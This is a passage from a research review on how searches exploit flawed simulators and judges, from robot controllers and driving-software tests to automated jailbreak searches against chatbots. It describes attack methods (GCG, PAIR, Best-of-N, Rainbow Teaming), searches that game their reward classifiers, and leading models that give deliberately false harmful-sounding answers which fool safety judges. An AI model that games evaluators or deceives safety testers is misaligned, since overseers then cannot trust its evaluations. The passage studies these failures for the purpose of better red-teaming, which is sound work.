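$$\text{maximise}\quad\big(\text{simulated fitness}(x),\ \text{predicted transferability}(x)\big).$$

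In the experiment, a population of 40 controllers evolved for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the team took the controller that differed most from the others, ran it on the real robot and measured the mismatch between the real and simulated paths of the robot's body. The program predicted an untested controller's mismatch by averaging the measured ones, giving more weight to controllers that behaved similarly in simulation. It judged similarity by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the direction the robot faced at the end. After the run, the team picked the fittest controller whose predicted transferability was above a threshold.

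Mouret and colleagues argue that it is much harder to use the ten trials to predict real fitness directly than to predict where the simulator fails. A program that predicts how far any gait will carry the robot has to learn a good deal of physics, and a handful of trials isn't enough for that. Predicting where the simulator fails can take a single rule. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a predictor only has to flag any simulation in which the robot's body rises above a certain height.

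The team compared the transferability approach with four alternatives: evolving directly on the robot, evolving in simulation and then transferring, transferring and then fine-tuning on the robot, and using real trials to predict fitness. The transferability approach produced the gaits that walked furthest on the real robot, and these gaits covered about the same distance in simulation. It gave up some performance to achieve this match, since the search found neither the best possible gait in simulation nor the best possible gait in reality, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. Direct evolution was a rather weak baseline because it had a population of four and only 20 trials.

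None of those four alternatives was a noisy simulator, but Koos, Mouret and Doncieux included a noise-based search modelled on Jakobi's in their longer article on the method. They report there that, after about ten real trials, their own approach found efficient controllers that transferred well. They object to noise mainly because choosing what to make noisy, and how, takes many experiments and fine-tuning for each new robot, especially one with legs.

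Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014), in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, add that adding noise to a simulation scales poorly, because the search needs more simulated runs to tell real features from random ones. They instead evolved controllers that a person could read and correct, for a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft that had to find a window and fly through it. The evolved controller succeeded 88% of the time in simulation. In real flight it succeeded 54% of the time, even after the team had adjusted it by hand, compared with 46% for a controller that a person had designed and tuned.

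The transferability approach has a similar weakness, because the search also maximises predicted transferability and can therefore favour controllers whose transferability the predictor overestimates. A predictor built from ten trials probably makes many such errors. Spreading the trials through the run reduces the problem somewhat, since each trial tests a controller from the population at that stage. A predictor trained entirely before the search would have no data from the regions the population later reaches.

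### A second simulator as a check

An easier check is to run the finished controllers in a second simulator. In *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), Eaton did this with the Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot that had to kick a ball without falling over. Eaton evolved the kicks in one simulator, V-REP, and tried them on the robot only after they had worked in another, Webots.

To test the filter, Eaton took ten kicks that had scored about equally well in V-REP and ran each one in Webots and on the Nao. Two were consistently unstable in Webots, and both made the real robot fall. Three more made the robot fall or wobble badly at some point in Webots. Two of these made the Nao fall, and the third kicked the ball well but was unstable at the end. Of the five kicks that were stable in Webots, four were stable on the real robot. The sample is tiny, and Eaton ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated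 ones to protect it, but Webots separated stable kicks from unstable ones quite well, which V-REP's scores could not do.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that run the same program to do a job together, such as fetching items or gathering in one place. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, along with their measured performance on real robots. All the controllers came from the same simulation model, the design model. They then ran the controllers in other models, which they call pseudo-realities. They had chosen one of these by hand in earlier work because controllers lost performance in it much as they did in reality.

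They measured prediction error as the squared relative difference between predicted and real performance, $\left((\bar\theta-\theta)/\theta\right)^2$. The median error was 1.0 for the design model and 0.26 for the handpicked pseudo-reality. Predicting that a swarm will fetch 20 items when it fetches 10 gives an error of 1.0, while an error of 0.26 means the prediction was off by about half the real value.

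Nearly all of the improvement came from evolved neural networks. For these, the design model had a median error of almost 26, typically predicting about six times the real performance, and the pseudo-reality cut the error to 1. For controllers that a program had assembled from ready-made modules, the error fell from 0.1 to 0.09. A flexible neural network can exploit a simulator in many more ways than a handful of fixed modules can, so the pseudo-reality had more error to reduce.

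The second model, the pseudo-reality, was much worse at choosing between controllers. Ligot and Birattari used both models to predict which controller in each of 43,520 pairs would do better on real robots. The design model was right 47% of the time and the pseudo-reality 54%, compared with 50% for chance. When the two controllers came from different kinds of design method, the pseudo-reality was right 67% of the time and the design model 51%. When they came from the same kind, both were right about 45% of the time. So the pseudo-reality can help predict that a whole class of controllers will perform far worse on real robots, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two controllers of the same kind.

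Ligot and Birattari tested whether the handpicked model, the pseudo-reality, was more realistic than the original, in which case controllers designed in it should work better on real robots. Using two design methods and two tasks, they generated 80 controllers, half in each model, and ran each on 20 real robots. Controllers from the method that assembles modules lost 29% of their simulated performance on the real robots when designed in the original model and 25% when designed in the pseudo-reality. Controllers from the method that evolves neural networks lost 81% and 86%, respectively. Neither difference is meaningful given the uncertainty in the figures.

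The pseudo-reality therefore predicted better mainly because the search had never optimised against it. Ligot and Birattari compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new data. The second simulator loses this advantage once somebody uses it for the search. Adrian Boeing and Thomas Bräunl, whose work Eaton describes, scored every candidate in several physics engines during evolution and combined the results. That makes the quirks of any one engine harder to exploit, but leaves no unused engine for an independent check.

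### Why the best score is too high

Overfitting inflates the best score even when the simulator is right on average. Let $\bar f_n(c)$ be the score of controller $c$ averaged over $n$ randomly drawn simulator settings, and let $\mu(c)$ be its average over every setting that could have come up. The search picks the controller with the highest $\bar f_n$. In 2018, Fabio Muratore and colleagues, who work on robot learning, wrote about the simulation optimisation bias, which is

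$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_c \bar f_n(c)\right]-\max_c \mu(c)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The first term is the best score that the search will report, on average. The second is $\mu(c^*)$, the true average score of the best controller, $c^*$. The difference can't be negative because the highest score in any draw of settings is at least as high as the score of $c^*$, which averages $\mu(c^*)$ across draws. The controller that the search picks has a true average of at most $\mu(c^*)$, so its reported score is, on average, too high by at least the bias.

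Suppose 100 controllers would all average 50 over many trials, and their scores on single trials have a standard deviation of 10. If each gets one trial, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest scorer will get about 75. With 25 trials each, the highest average will be about 55, and with 100 trials about 52.5. If somebody runs the winner again under freshly drawn settings, it will score 50 on average, because the new trials played no part in choosing it.

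More trials reduce only random sampling error. If every setting the simulator can produce gives the robot's feet too much grip, then $\mu$ itself is wrong, and neither fresh trials nor a larger $n$ will reveal it.

Roboticists now widely use domain randomisation, which, like Jakobi's method, randomly varies the simulator's settings from trial to trial. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Muratore and colleagues combined randomisation with an estimate of the bias, which they used to decide when to stop training. Even so, Ligot and Birattari do not expect simulated predictors, however accurate, ever to replace trials on physical robots.

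### Failures that exist only in the model

An engineer can also use the search to find situations in which a system fails. A flaw in the simulator can then produce a failure that the real system would never have.

Engineers using model checking, a technique for finding errors in software and circuits, ran into this problem early. A model checker searches everything a design could do for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule, called a counterexample. Real designs have too many states to search individually, so engineers merge similar ones. They construct the merged model, or abstraction, so that it can do everything the real design can do. If the abstraction never breaks the rule, neither does the design. But the abstraction can often do things the design can't, and a counterexample that relies on one of them is spurious.

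An engineer checking that a ticket machine never issues a ticket for fewer than three coins might merge the machine's states into "no coins" and "some coins". In this abstraction, a customer can insert one coin and get a ticket, because "some coins" includes the three-coin state, in which the machine issues tickets. The real machine would keep waiting after one coin.

In 2000, Edmund Clarke and colleagues published an automatic way to handle this, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The program replays the counterexample step by step on the real design. If every step works, the error is real. If the replay gets stuck, the program splits the group where it got stuck. Here the replay gets stuck at one coin, so the program separates "one or two coins" from "three or more".

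The checker then finds another counterexample, in which the customer inserts two coins. The first coin leads to the state "one or two". Since adding a coin to two makes three, the abstraction allows a ticket after the second. On the real machine, two coins don't buy a ticket, so the replay gets stuck again and the program separates one coin from two. After that, no counterexample is left, which proves the rule.

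CEGAR relies on two conditions that testers of robots and cars rarely have. First, the abstraction can do everything the real design can, so finding no failure in the abstraction proves that the real design has none. A physics simulator can easily leave out something that would have caused a failure. Second, the checker has an exact description of the real design, so replaying a counterexample on it takes little more than computing time, while replaying a simulated crash in reality takes a car and a test track. When the design has a finite number of states, the splitting must also end eventually, a guarantee that William Punch's physicists did not have when they corrected their energy model.

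The replay step still makes sense without those conditions. Several groups have done something similar with driving software, using a second simulator in place of the real car.

### Crashes that did not recur

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, which uses a camera and other sensors to warn a driver about pedestrians. They ran the same kind of search in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In both, one pedestrian crossed a straight road from the right. The search could change only five numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. It looked for scenarios that brought the pedestrian as close as possible to the warning area in front of the car and, in both distance and time, to the car itself.

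A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. A near miss meant passing within a metre, or coming within half a second of a collision. The team ran the search 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes per run, and got 400 scenarios from each simulator. The totals nearly matched, with 229 safety violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

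The team then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

| Where the search found the violation | Violations found | Violation recurred in the other simulator | PeVi detected the pedestrian there | No longer a near miss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

In 106 of the PreScan cases, the simulated car and pedestrian moved slightly differently in Pro-SiVIC and no longer came close to each other, so PeVi's performance had little effect on the result. A search for near collisions tends to find scenarios that depend on exact timing, and these are the scenarios that small differences in motion are most likely to disrupt.

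The 151 violations that did not recur are unconfirmed but not necessarily spurious, because nobody ran them on a real car and Pro-SiVIC could be the simulator that was wrong. The direction of the replay also matters a lot. A team that had replayed only Pro-SiVIC's violations in PreScan would have concluded that the simulators nearly always agreed.

In both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every generated scenario where the car was going at least 72 km/h. Otherwise, the two sets of results suggested different causes. Most of the PreScan violations involved a fast car, while most of the Pro-SiVIC violations depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. A developer deciding what to fix could have put some trust in the speed pattern, even though most of the PreScan scenarios had failed to recur.

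Rerunning a test in the same simulator can also change the result. Software testers call such tests flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that driving simulators should in theory be repeatable, since fixing the random seed fixes every random choice. In practice, physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes can all make two runs differ.

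Estimates of how often simulated tests are flaky vary widely. In 2023, Mohammad Hossein Amini and colleagues examined two open-source simulators and five test set-ups, and found that flakiness was common and could significantly affect the results of randomised searches. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, which found that a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%, depending on what counted as a failed test. These figures come from different simulators and definitions, so they don't really contradict each other.

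Even a low rate of random failures matters in a search that runs thousands of tests. Suppose 10,000 scenarios are all safe, but each has a 2% chance of failing at random. The search will record about 200 failures. Rerunning those 200 will leave about four, and rerunning those four will probably leave none. Rerunning failed tests therefore takes little extra computing and removes most random errors, but it can't remove an error that the simulator makes every time.

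The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that researchers had proposed very few other solutions. Discarding flaky tests can hide real weaknesses, because these may also cause failures only intermittently. If a car fails to stop for a pedestrian one time in twenty, most reruns will show no failure. Recording how often each scenario fails would keep evidence of such failures.

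### Counting only the failures that two simulators share

Borg and colleagues recommended that testers use more than one simulator. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, turned this into a rule for reporting failures. They tested neural networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane, and a test failed if the car left the road. A search generated difficult roads in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which use different physics. The team ran each road in both simulators and grouped the roads by their number of turns and how sharply they curved. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates:

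$$p_{\text{joint}}=p_{\text{BeamNG}}\times p_{\text{Udacity}}.$$

The joint rate was zero if every road in a group made the car fail in one simulator and none did in the other. This happened with a group of three-turn roads, where the car left the road in Udacity but stayed on it in BeamNG. The car also stayed on the road in a third simulator, which the team used as the reference for what would really happen.

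They tested three networks, each trained in two ways, and measured how well BeamNG, Udacity and the combination predicted failures in the reference simulator. The score combines precision with the share of true failures caught, and a perfect score is 1. The combination came first in four of the six cases. Averaged over all six, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG alone and 0.50 for Udacity. The combination was therefore only slightly better than BeamNG, and its main benefit was protection against choosing the worse simulator. That is still useful because testers usually can't tell beforehand which simulator is worse.

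The rule also leaves out real failures that show up in only one simulator. If Borg and colleagues had kept only the violations that recurred, they would have dropped 175 of their 465, and some of those 175 were probably real.

Agreement between simulators is convincing only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly reports a crash on 10% of safe roads. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of safe roads. But if half of each simulator's false crashes come from the same cause, such as a tyre model that both developers took from the same textbook, both will be wrong on about 5% of safe roads. Adding a third simulator with the same tyre model won't get the figure below 5%. A search for failures that all the simulators report will also favour those roads, because false failures there still score well.

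The simulators in the robot studies may have shared errors. One of the kicks that Eaton transferred to the Nao became slightly unstable at the end, and Eaton suspected that neither simulator had the right friction for the real floor. The overlap can be far greater when the pseudo-reality is the same simulator run with different noise settings, as described in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*. Such a check can catch a controller that depends on one level of noise, but any error in how the simulator handles collisions will be present in both runs. Two language-model judges with similar training could share mistakes in the same way.

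The driving results can't show how common shared errors are, because Biagiola and colleagues used another simulator as their reference. It was a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a particular vehicle, in this case a one-sixteenth-scale model car. An earlier study had found that driving networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles in the twin and on the real model car, which is some reason to trust it. But Biagiola and colleagues gave their simulated roads the same look, trained each network on images from all three simulators, and varied only the shape of the road. If all three simulators modeled a car's grip on sharp bends incorrectly in the same way, Biagiola and colleagues would have counted the resulting crash as a correctly predicted failure.

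## From 2022 to 2024: language-model attacks scored by classifiers

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so testing one requires no simulated physics. Researchers running automated searches against chatbots therefore avoided most of the environment artifacts that had troubled roboticists, but the judge was much harder to build. A few lines of code can measure how far a simulated robot walked, while deciding whether a reply is harmful takes some understanding of language. Researchers used trained classifiers to decide this, and the classifiers sometimes mislabel replies.

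In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive.

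Without any feedback, the attacker wrote half a million different questions, and the judge flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444. The team then tried several ways of feeding the scores back to the attacker. The most effective was reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$-\log(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain. Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 earns the attacker as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9, even if the reply is no more offensive. The attacker therefore has a strong incentive to find whatever the judge is surest about.

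The team also penalised the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing, to stop it from repeating one successful question. With the weakest penalty, the judge flagged more than 40% of the replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

That may well be a real weakness, since it's easy to imagine a chatbot giving a crude answer to that question. But when most of the attempts follow one pattern, the precision of the search depends on how well the classifier handles that pattern. If the classifier misjudges it, the error can't be detected from the 40% figure, because the same classifier produced both that figure and the reward.

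Perez and colleagues wrote that if a classifier produces many false positives, testers should use it only to find candidates, which other classifiers or people then confirm. If their own classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless replies to the first half million questions, about 4,900 of the 18,444 findings were false positives.

The classifier in this experiment acted as a reward model, a trained model that gives text a numerical score for a search or a training run to maximise. Developers usually train reward models on human rankings of several replies, so that the model learns to give higher scores to the replies people preferred.

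Dharna and colleagues include a well-known case of a search optimizing too hard against such a model. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story the team started, the language model steered it to a wedding party. In one instance, it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

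### Keeping the best attack of each kind

A developer trying to fix a chatbot learns little from thousands of questions about being invisible. To get more varied attacks, some researchers turned to MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Mouret was also one of the roboticists behind the transferability approach.

The user of MAP-Elites chooses a few features and divides each into bins, which gives a grid of cells called the archive. The algorithm puts some random solutions in the grid and then repeats one simple step. It picks a solution from the archive, changes it a little, and measures the fitness and features of the result. The features determine which cell the new solution belongs in. If that cell is empty, or if the new solution is fitter than the current occupant, the new solution takes the cell. Writing $f(x)$ for the fitness of solution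 $x$ and $d(x)$ for its features, the algorithm looks for

$$x_z=\arg\max_{x:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

in every cell $z$. An ordinary evolutionary search tries to find one winner, while MAP-Elites tries to find one for each combination of features.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this algorithm to jailbreaks. Its main archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. In each round, the program took a prompt from the archive and chose a different cell to aim for. A language model rewrote the prompt to fit that cell's category and then its style. The program discarded the new prompt if it was too similar to the original. Otherwise, it sent the new prompt to the target model, and an evaluator decided whether to replace the one already in the cell.

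The method can adapt a prompt that succeeds in one cell for use in others. For instance, a prompt that gets help with planning a burglary may need only small changes to get help with hacking. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues prevented it from building on earlier prompts in this way.

A prompt that the evaluator wrongly scores as a success can spread in the same way. A full archive that appears to show 100 separate weaknesses may contain 100 variants of a prompt that exploits one evaluator error. Each cell also keeps the highest-scoring prompt found for it, so the bias that inflates the best score in a simulator can occur in every cell.

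### How Rainbow Teaming fooled its own classifier

In the first version of Rainbow Teaming, a prompt's fitness was the probability that a classifier called the target's reply unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found some real jailbreaks but also filled the archive with prompts that didn't work. By Samvelyan's account, repeated rewriting had produced text very unlike the target's training data, which sometimes got past the target's safety training. But the text was also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier began to label safe replies as unsafe. The search then favoured the prompts that caused those mistakes.

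A strange prompt can affect a classifier meant to judge replies in at least two ways. The prompt may draw a reply that is safe but unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Or the classifier may read the prompt along with the reply, as safety classifiers often do, and react to the prompt. Samvelyan's account does not distinguish between these two effects.

The rule for updating the archive made these mistakes hard to undo. Suppose a strange prompt gets a harmless reply, and the classifier gives that reply a 0.999 probability of being unsafe. If the search later finds a real jailbreak for the same cell and the classifier gives it 0.97, the program discards the jailbreak.

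The team replaced the score with a comparison. The language model Llama 2 70B read the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, without seeing the prompts, and chose the more harmful reply. The program repeated the comparison several times, swapping the order of the replies because such judges can favour a position, and used the majority choice.

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons why a comparison should work better. Earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. They expected this to matter especially in a search, which tends to exploit the grader's mistakes. A score with a fixed maximum also can't distinguish between prompts that have reached it, whereas a judge comparing two very harmful replies can still pick the worse one.

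A comparison may also cancel out errors that both replies share. Suppose a judge rates each reply's harmfulness as $h+b$, where $h$ is the true value and $b$ is an error caused by an odd feature of the text. If both replies have that feature, the difference is $(h_1+b)-(h_2+b)=h_1-h_2$, and the judge picks the more harmful one. This doesn't help when only the new reply has the feature, so a trick can still win a cell. But a real jailbreak with the same feature can then win it back, which was much harder when the trick had already scored 0.999.

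### How good is the evidence for comparisons?

The team tested the two versions against Llama 2-chat 7B. In the score-based version, the search judge, which guides the attacker, was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The team evaluated both archives with Llama Guard and with GPT-4, a held-out judge that neither version had optimised against. The score-based search had the higher ASR according to Llama Guard but the lower ASR according to GPT-4. It also made few changes to its archive after reaching Llama Guard's maximum score, while the comparison-based search kept replacing prompts.

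The reversal is good evidence that the score-based search had exploited Llama Guard. It is weaker evidence that comparing replies fixed the problem, because the team also switched to a different model with different instructions and stopped showing the judge the prompts. Llama 2 70B might have done nearly as well scoring one reply at a time. To find out, the team would have had to run the search with the same model in both roles, scoring single replies and comparing them.

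The judge also has to pick a winner in every comparison, so when both prompts get refusals, it picks the more harmful refusal and the winning prompt stays in the archive. The team therefore still needed GPT-4 and Llama Guard to test whether the archived prompts worked at all, by calculating an ASR. In a check on 100 replies, people agreed with GPT-4 about as often as they agreed with each other.

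Another of the paper's experiments gives some reassurance about the comparison-based archives. The team sent Llama 2-chat 7B the prompts that the search had found for Mistral 7B, a model with fairly weak safeguards. Llama Guard had classified 96% of them as successes on Mistral, but only 1% on Llama 2-chat, even with four tries per prompt. If the wording of the prompts had been enough to trigger Llama Guard, the second figure would have been high too, so Llama Guard must have been responding mostly to differences between the two models' replies.

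The cybersecurity results are less reassuring. The team searched for prompts that would make a model help with a cyberattack or write insecure code, using the method of an existing benchmark, CyberSecEval, both to guide the search and to score the final archives. CyberSecEvalCounted every prompt as a success on all four targets. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% on two of the targets and 80% on the other two, where one finding in five was therefore spurious. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that cybersecurity needed a better evaluation.

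The choice of final judge can make an even bigger difference. In a test on 100 specific harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, the search produced 1,000 prompts. JailbreakBench's own classifier counted eight of them as jailbreaks, while Llama Guard counted 66. Both classifiers scored replies to the same prompts, so either at least one misclassified many replies or the two applied very different standards of harm.

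### False comments in the code

ACES, a program that Julien Pourcel and colleagues built in 2024 to generate Python puzzles, had a similar problem with a different part of MAP-Elites. According to Dharna and colleagues, one language model wrote a puzzle and its solution, and the program checked that the solution was correct. A second model, the labeller, read the code and listed which of ten programming skills the puzzle required. That list determined the puzzle's cell in the archive, and the aim was to fill the cell for every combination of skills.

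In one experiment, the team gave the program only three puzzles to start from. The first model began putting comments at the top of its code that listed skills the puzzle supposedly needed, such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The code itself was simple and used none of these skills. The labeller copied them from the comments, so most of the archive filled up with trivial puzzles labelled as needing skills they didn't.

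The correctness check could not catch this because the solutions were correct. The search in ACES exploited the features $d$, whereas in Rainbow Teaming it had exploited the fitness $f$. The same failure can happen in red-teaming. If a labeller categorises attacks after reading the attacker's own descriptions of them, an archive that seems to cover 100 kinds of attack may cover far fewer. Rainbow Teaming avoids relying on a labeller by choosing the cell first and asking for a prompt to fit it, but the prompt may not fit.

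Pourcel's team solved the problem by showing the labeller the solution without the comments. This was a clean fix, because Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so removing them took away nothing that the labeller needed. (A misleading function name could still cause trouble.)

If the attacker's text is hidden from a jailbreak judge, the judge can't always tell whether a response is harmful. "Yes, about two hours before bedtime" could answer a question about melatonin or about poisoning someone. It might be enough to show the judge the original harmful request without the attacker's rewriting of it, since the attacker can't change the original request from one attempt to the next.

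### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

In the Rainbow Teaming case, the classifier labeled safe replies as unsafe. A reply can also answer a harmful request willingly and at length without containing anything that would help someone do harm.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) argued that this was a common reason for inflated results. Papers often reported success rates near 100%, but the evaluation methods of the time rated jailbreaks as significantly more effective than human judges did. The ratings differed because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, which a judge misses if it checks only whether the target refused.

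Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, uses requests that a model can satisfy only with specific, harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the reply is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a version of the judge's instructions. Under these instructions, the judge decides whether the target refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the reply was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A vague reply gets low marks even if the target agreed to help. But neither scale measures whether the reply is correct, so a detailed, confident reply could get top marks on both even if its method would never work. The judge must also choose the higher mark when in doubt.

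It is hard to do better, because checking a bomb recipe takes an expert and possibly a bomb. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round this. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in maths or biology. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. If a model gets a share $A_0$ of the questions right before the refusal training, and a share $A_J$ right when a jailbreak gets it to answer, the loss can be written as

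$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 40% has paid a tax of 50%.

The team tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and found that they consistently reduced accuracy. In the models trained to refuse maths, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This is the worst case, so it doesn't mean that jailbroken answers are usually worthless. The results also come from models with artificial refusals on harmless topics. A jailbreak that ruins a long calculation may do much less damage to a recipe the model can recite from memory.

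### Harmful-sounding answers that are false

The answers in those experiments were bad because the jailbreak had damaged the model's performance. A model may also give a bad answer when it could have given a good one. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors or are harmless in practice. The models did this even when they had other options, such as refusing. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within the same model family, with no apparent cause. More capable models wrote more convincing false answers.

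These answers fooled every jailbreak judge the team tested that read only the model's output. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, could detect them reliably. The team checked its probes on questions with verifiable answers, so it did not have to rely on opinion to decide which answers were false. But a probe requires access to the target model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The judges' failure also does not show how often models give such answers in ordinary use.

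False answers can mislead an attacker's search as well as a tester's. Panfilov and colleagues found that these answers noticeably obscured the results of existing jailbreak attacks. When a worthless answer receives a high score, the score gives no reason to continue the search. Security engineers call a decoy like this a honeypot.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the effect on purpose by generating about 5,000 useless replies to harmful requests. In one example from the paper's slides, a chatbot explains how to send hate mail to a public figure, with advice such as finding invisible stamps and whispering the person's name while spinning round. Four automated judges called the reply harmful, but a human did not. The team then trained models to avoid both useful and useless replies to harmful requests, but to prefer the useless ones if the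 safeguards failed. On one of the models, Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded slightly less often than with the same defence alone, and human annotators found the replies that got through less actionable and often nonsensical.

### Is compliance without useful content a real weakness?

Some researchers score whether an answer is useful, because harmful instructions do harm only if someone can follow them. Simko and colleagues argue that a vague or misleading reply is not equivalent to a set of working instructions, although most evaluations treat them as the same failure. Scoring usefulness can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack gets past the target's refusals 95% of the time but confuses it so much that only 10% of those answers are correct, while another gets past 60% of the time and leaves 80% of the answers correct. The first attack ranks higher if testers count only refusals,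 but it produces a correct answer 9.5% of the time, compared with 48% for the second. A search rewarded only for avoiding refusals would therefore favor the first attack, even though the developer should worry more about the second.

On the other side, developers train models to refuse such requests, and a prompt that stops the refusal has defeated that safeguard whatever the model says next. A wrong recipe may show only that this model didn't know the right one, and the next version might know it. It is also hard to check whether an answer is useful, so a developer could easily dismiss a dangerous one as empty. A non-expert probably couldn't tell a real chemical procedure from a subtly broken one.

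Much of this disagreement is about whether a useless answer is a sign that useful ones will follow, which depends on why the answer was useless. If the target lacked the knowledge, the finding is a serious warning, because newer models usually know more. If the prompt itself made the answer worse, it may go on producing poor answers, and a test like the one by Nikolić and colleagues can estimate how poor. If the target gave a false answer when it could have given a correct one, the attacker gained nothing this time, but a developer can hardly rely on a tendency that varies unpredictably from one model to the next. Even Simko and colleagues, who train models to give useless answers, count those answers as failures, and they warn that encouraging models to fool judges could create new vulnerabilities.

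So neither side's definition works for every purpose. A prompt can stop the target from refusing without getting usable help from it, in which case $W(x)$ is 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second. An empty jailbreak is a spurious finding only if the tester reports it as evidence that the prompt gets usable help. The distinction doesn't arise for some harms. When the chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested insulted a user, the insult itself was the harm.

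## Human audits of jailbreak judges, 2025 to 2026

Suppose a search makes 1,000 attempts against a well-defended model, and one of them truly succeeds. The judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. In the formula for precision given earlier, the prevalence $\pi$ is 0.001, the sensitivity $\eta$ is 0.9 and the false-positive rate $\phi$ is 0.02, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.02}\approx 0.043.$$

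The judge will flag about 21 replies, of which about one is real.

A search that stops at the first flagged reply will stop after about 48 attempts on average, and there is a 96% chance that the reply is harmless. Now suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100 requests, and every attempt has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of truly succeeding. The judge will flag something for practically every request, so the ASR will be 100%. About 63 of the requests will have at least one real success. So even though 96% of the flagged replies are harmless, the true figure is 63%, not 4%. (All this assumes that the attempts and the judge's mistakes are independent.)

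The 2% figure was made up. Nobody can learn a judge's error rates from its verdicts alone, so people have to read the replies. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026.

### What people found in the flagged replies

Leo Schwinn and colleagues published a large audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, in March 2026. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging replies. The targets were four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B (1B means one billion parameters). The team left out commercial models because developers change them without notice and often suspended accounts that sent so much harmful material.

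They sent the requests unaltered, sampling many replies, and also used four attacks. GCG uses the target's gradients to choose text that, when added to the request, makes the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG-REINFORCE works similarly but also uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts, each with small random changes to the characters, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

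StrongREJECT's judge scored every reply from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 and above as harmful. A recipe that wouldn't work could still count as harmful, because labellers rated compliance, not accuracy. The team labelled 2,370 replies and used an annotation service for another 4,272. The service's labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the team agreed with 95% of the verdicts in the 90 assignments it reviewed.

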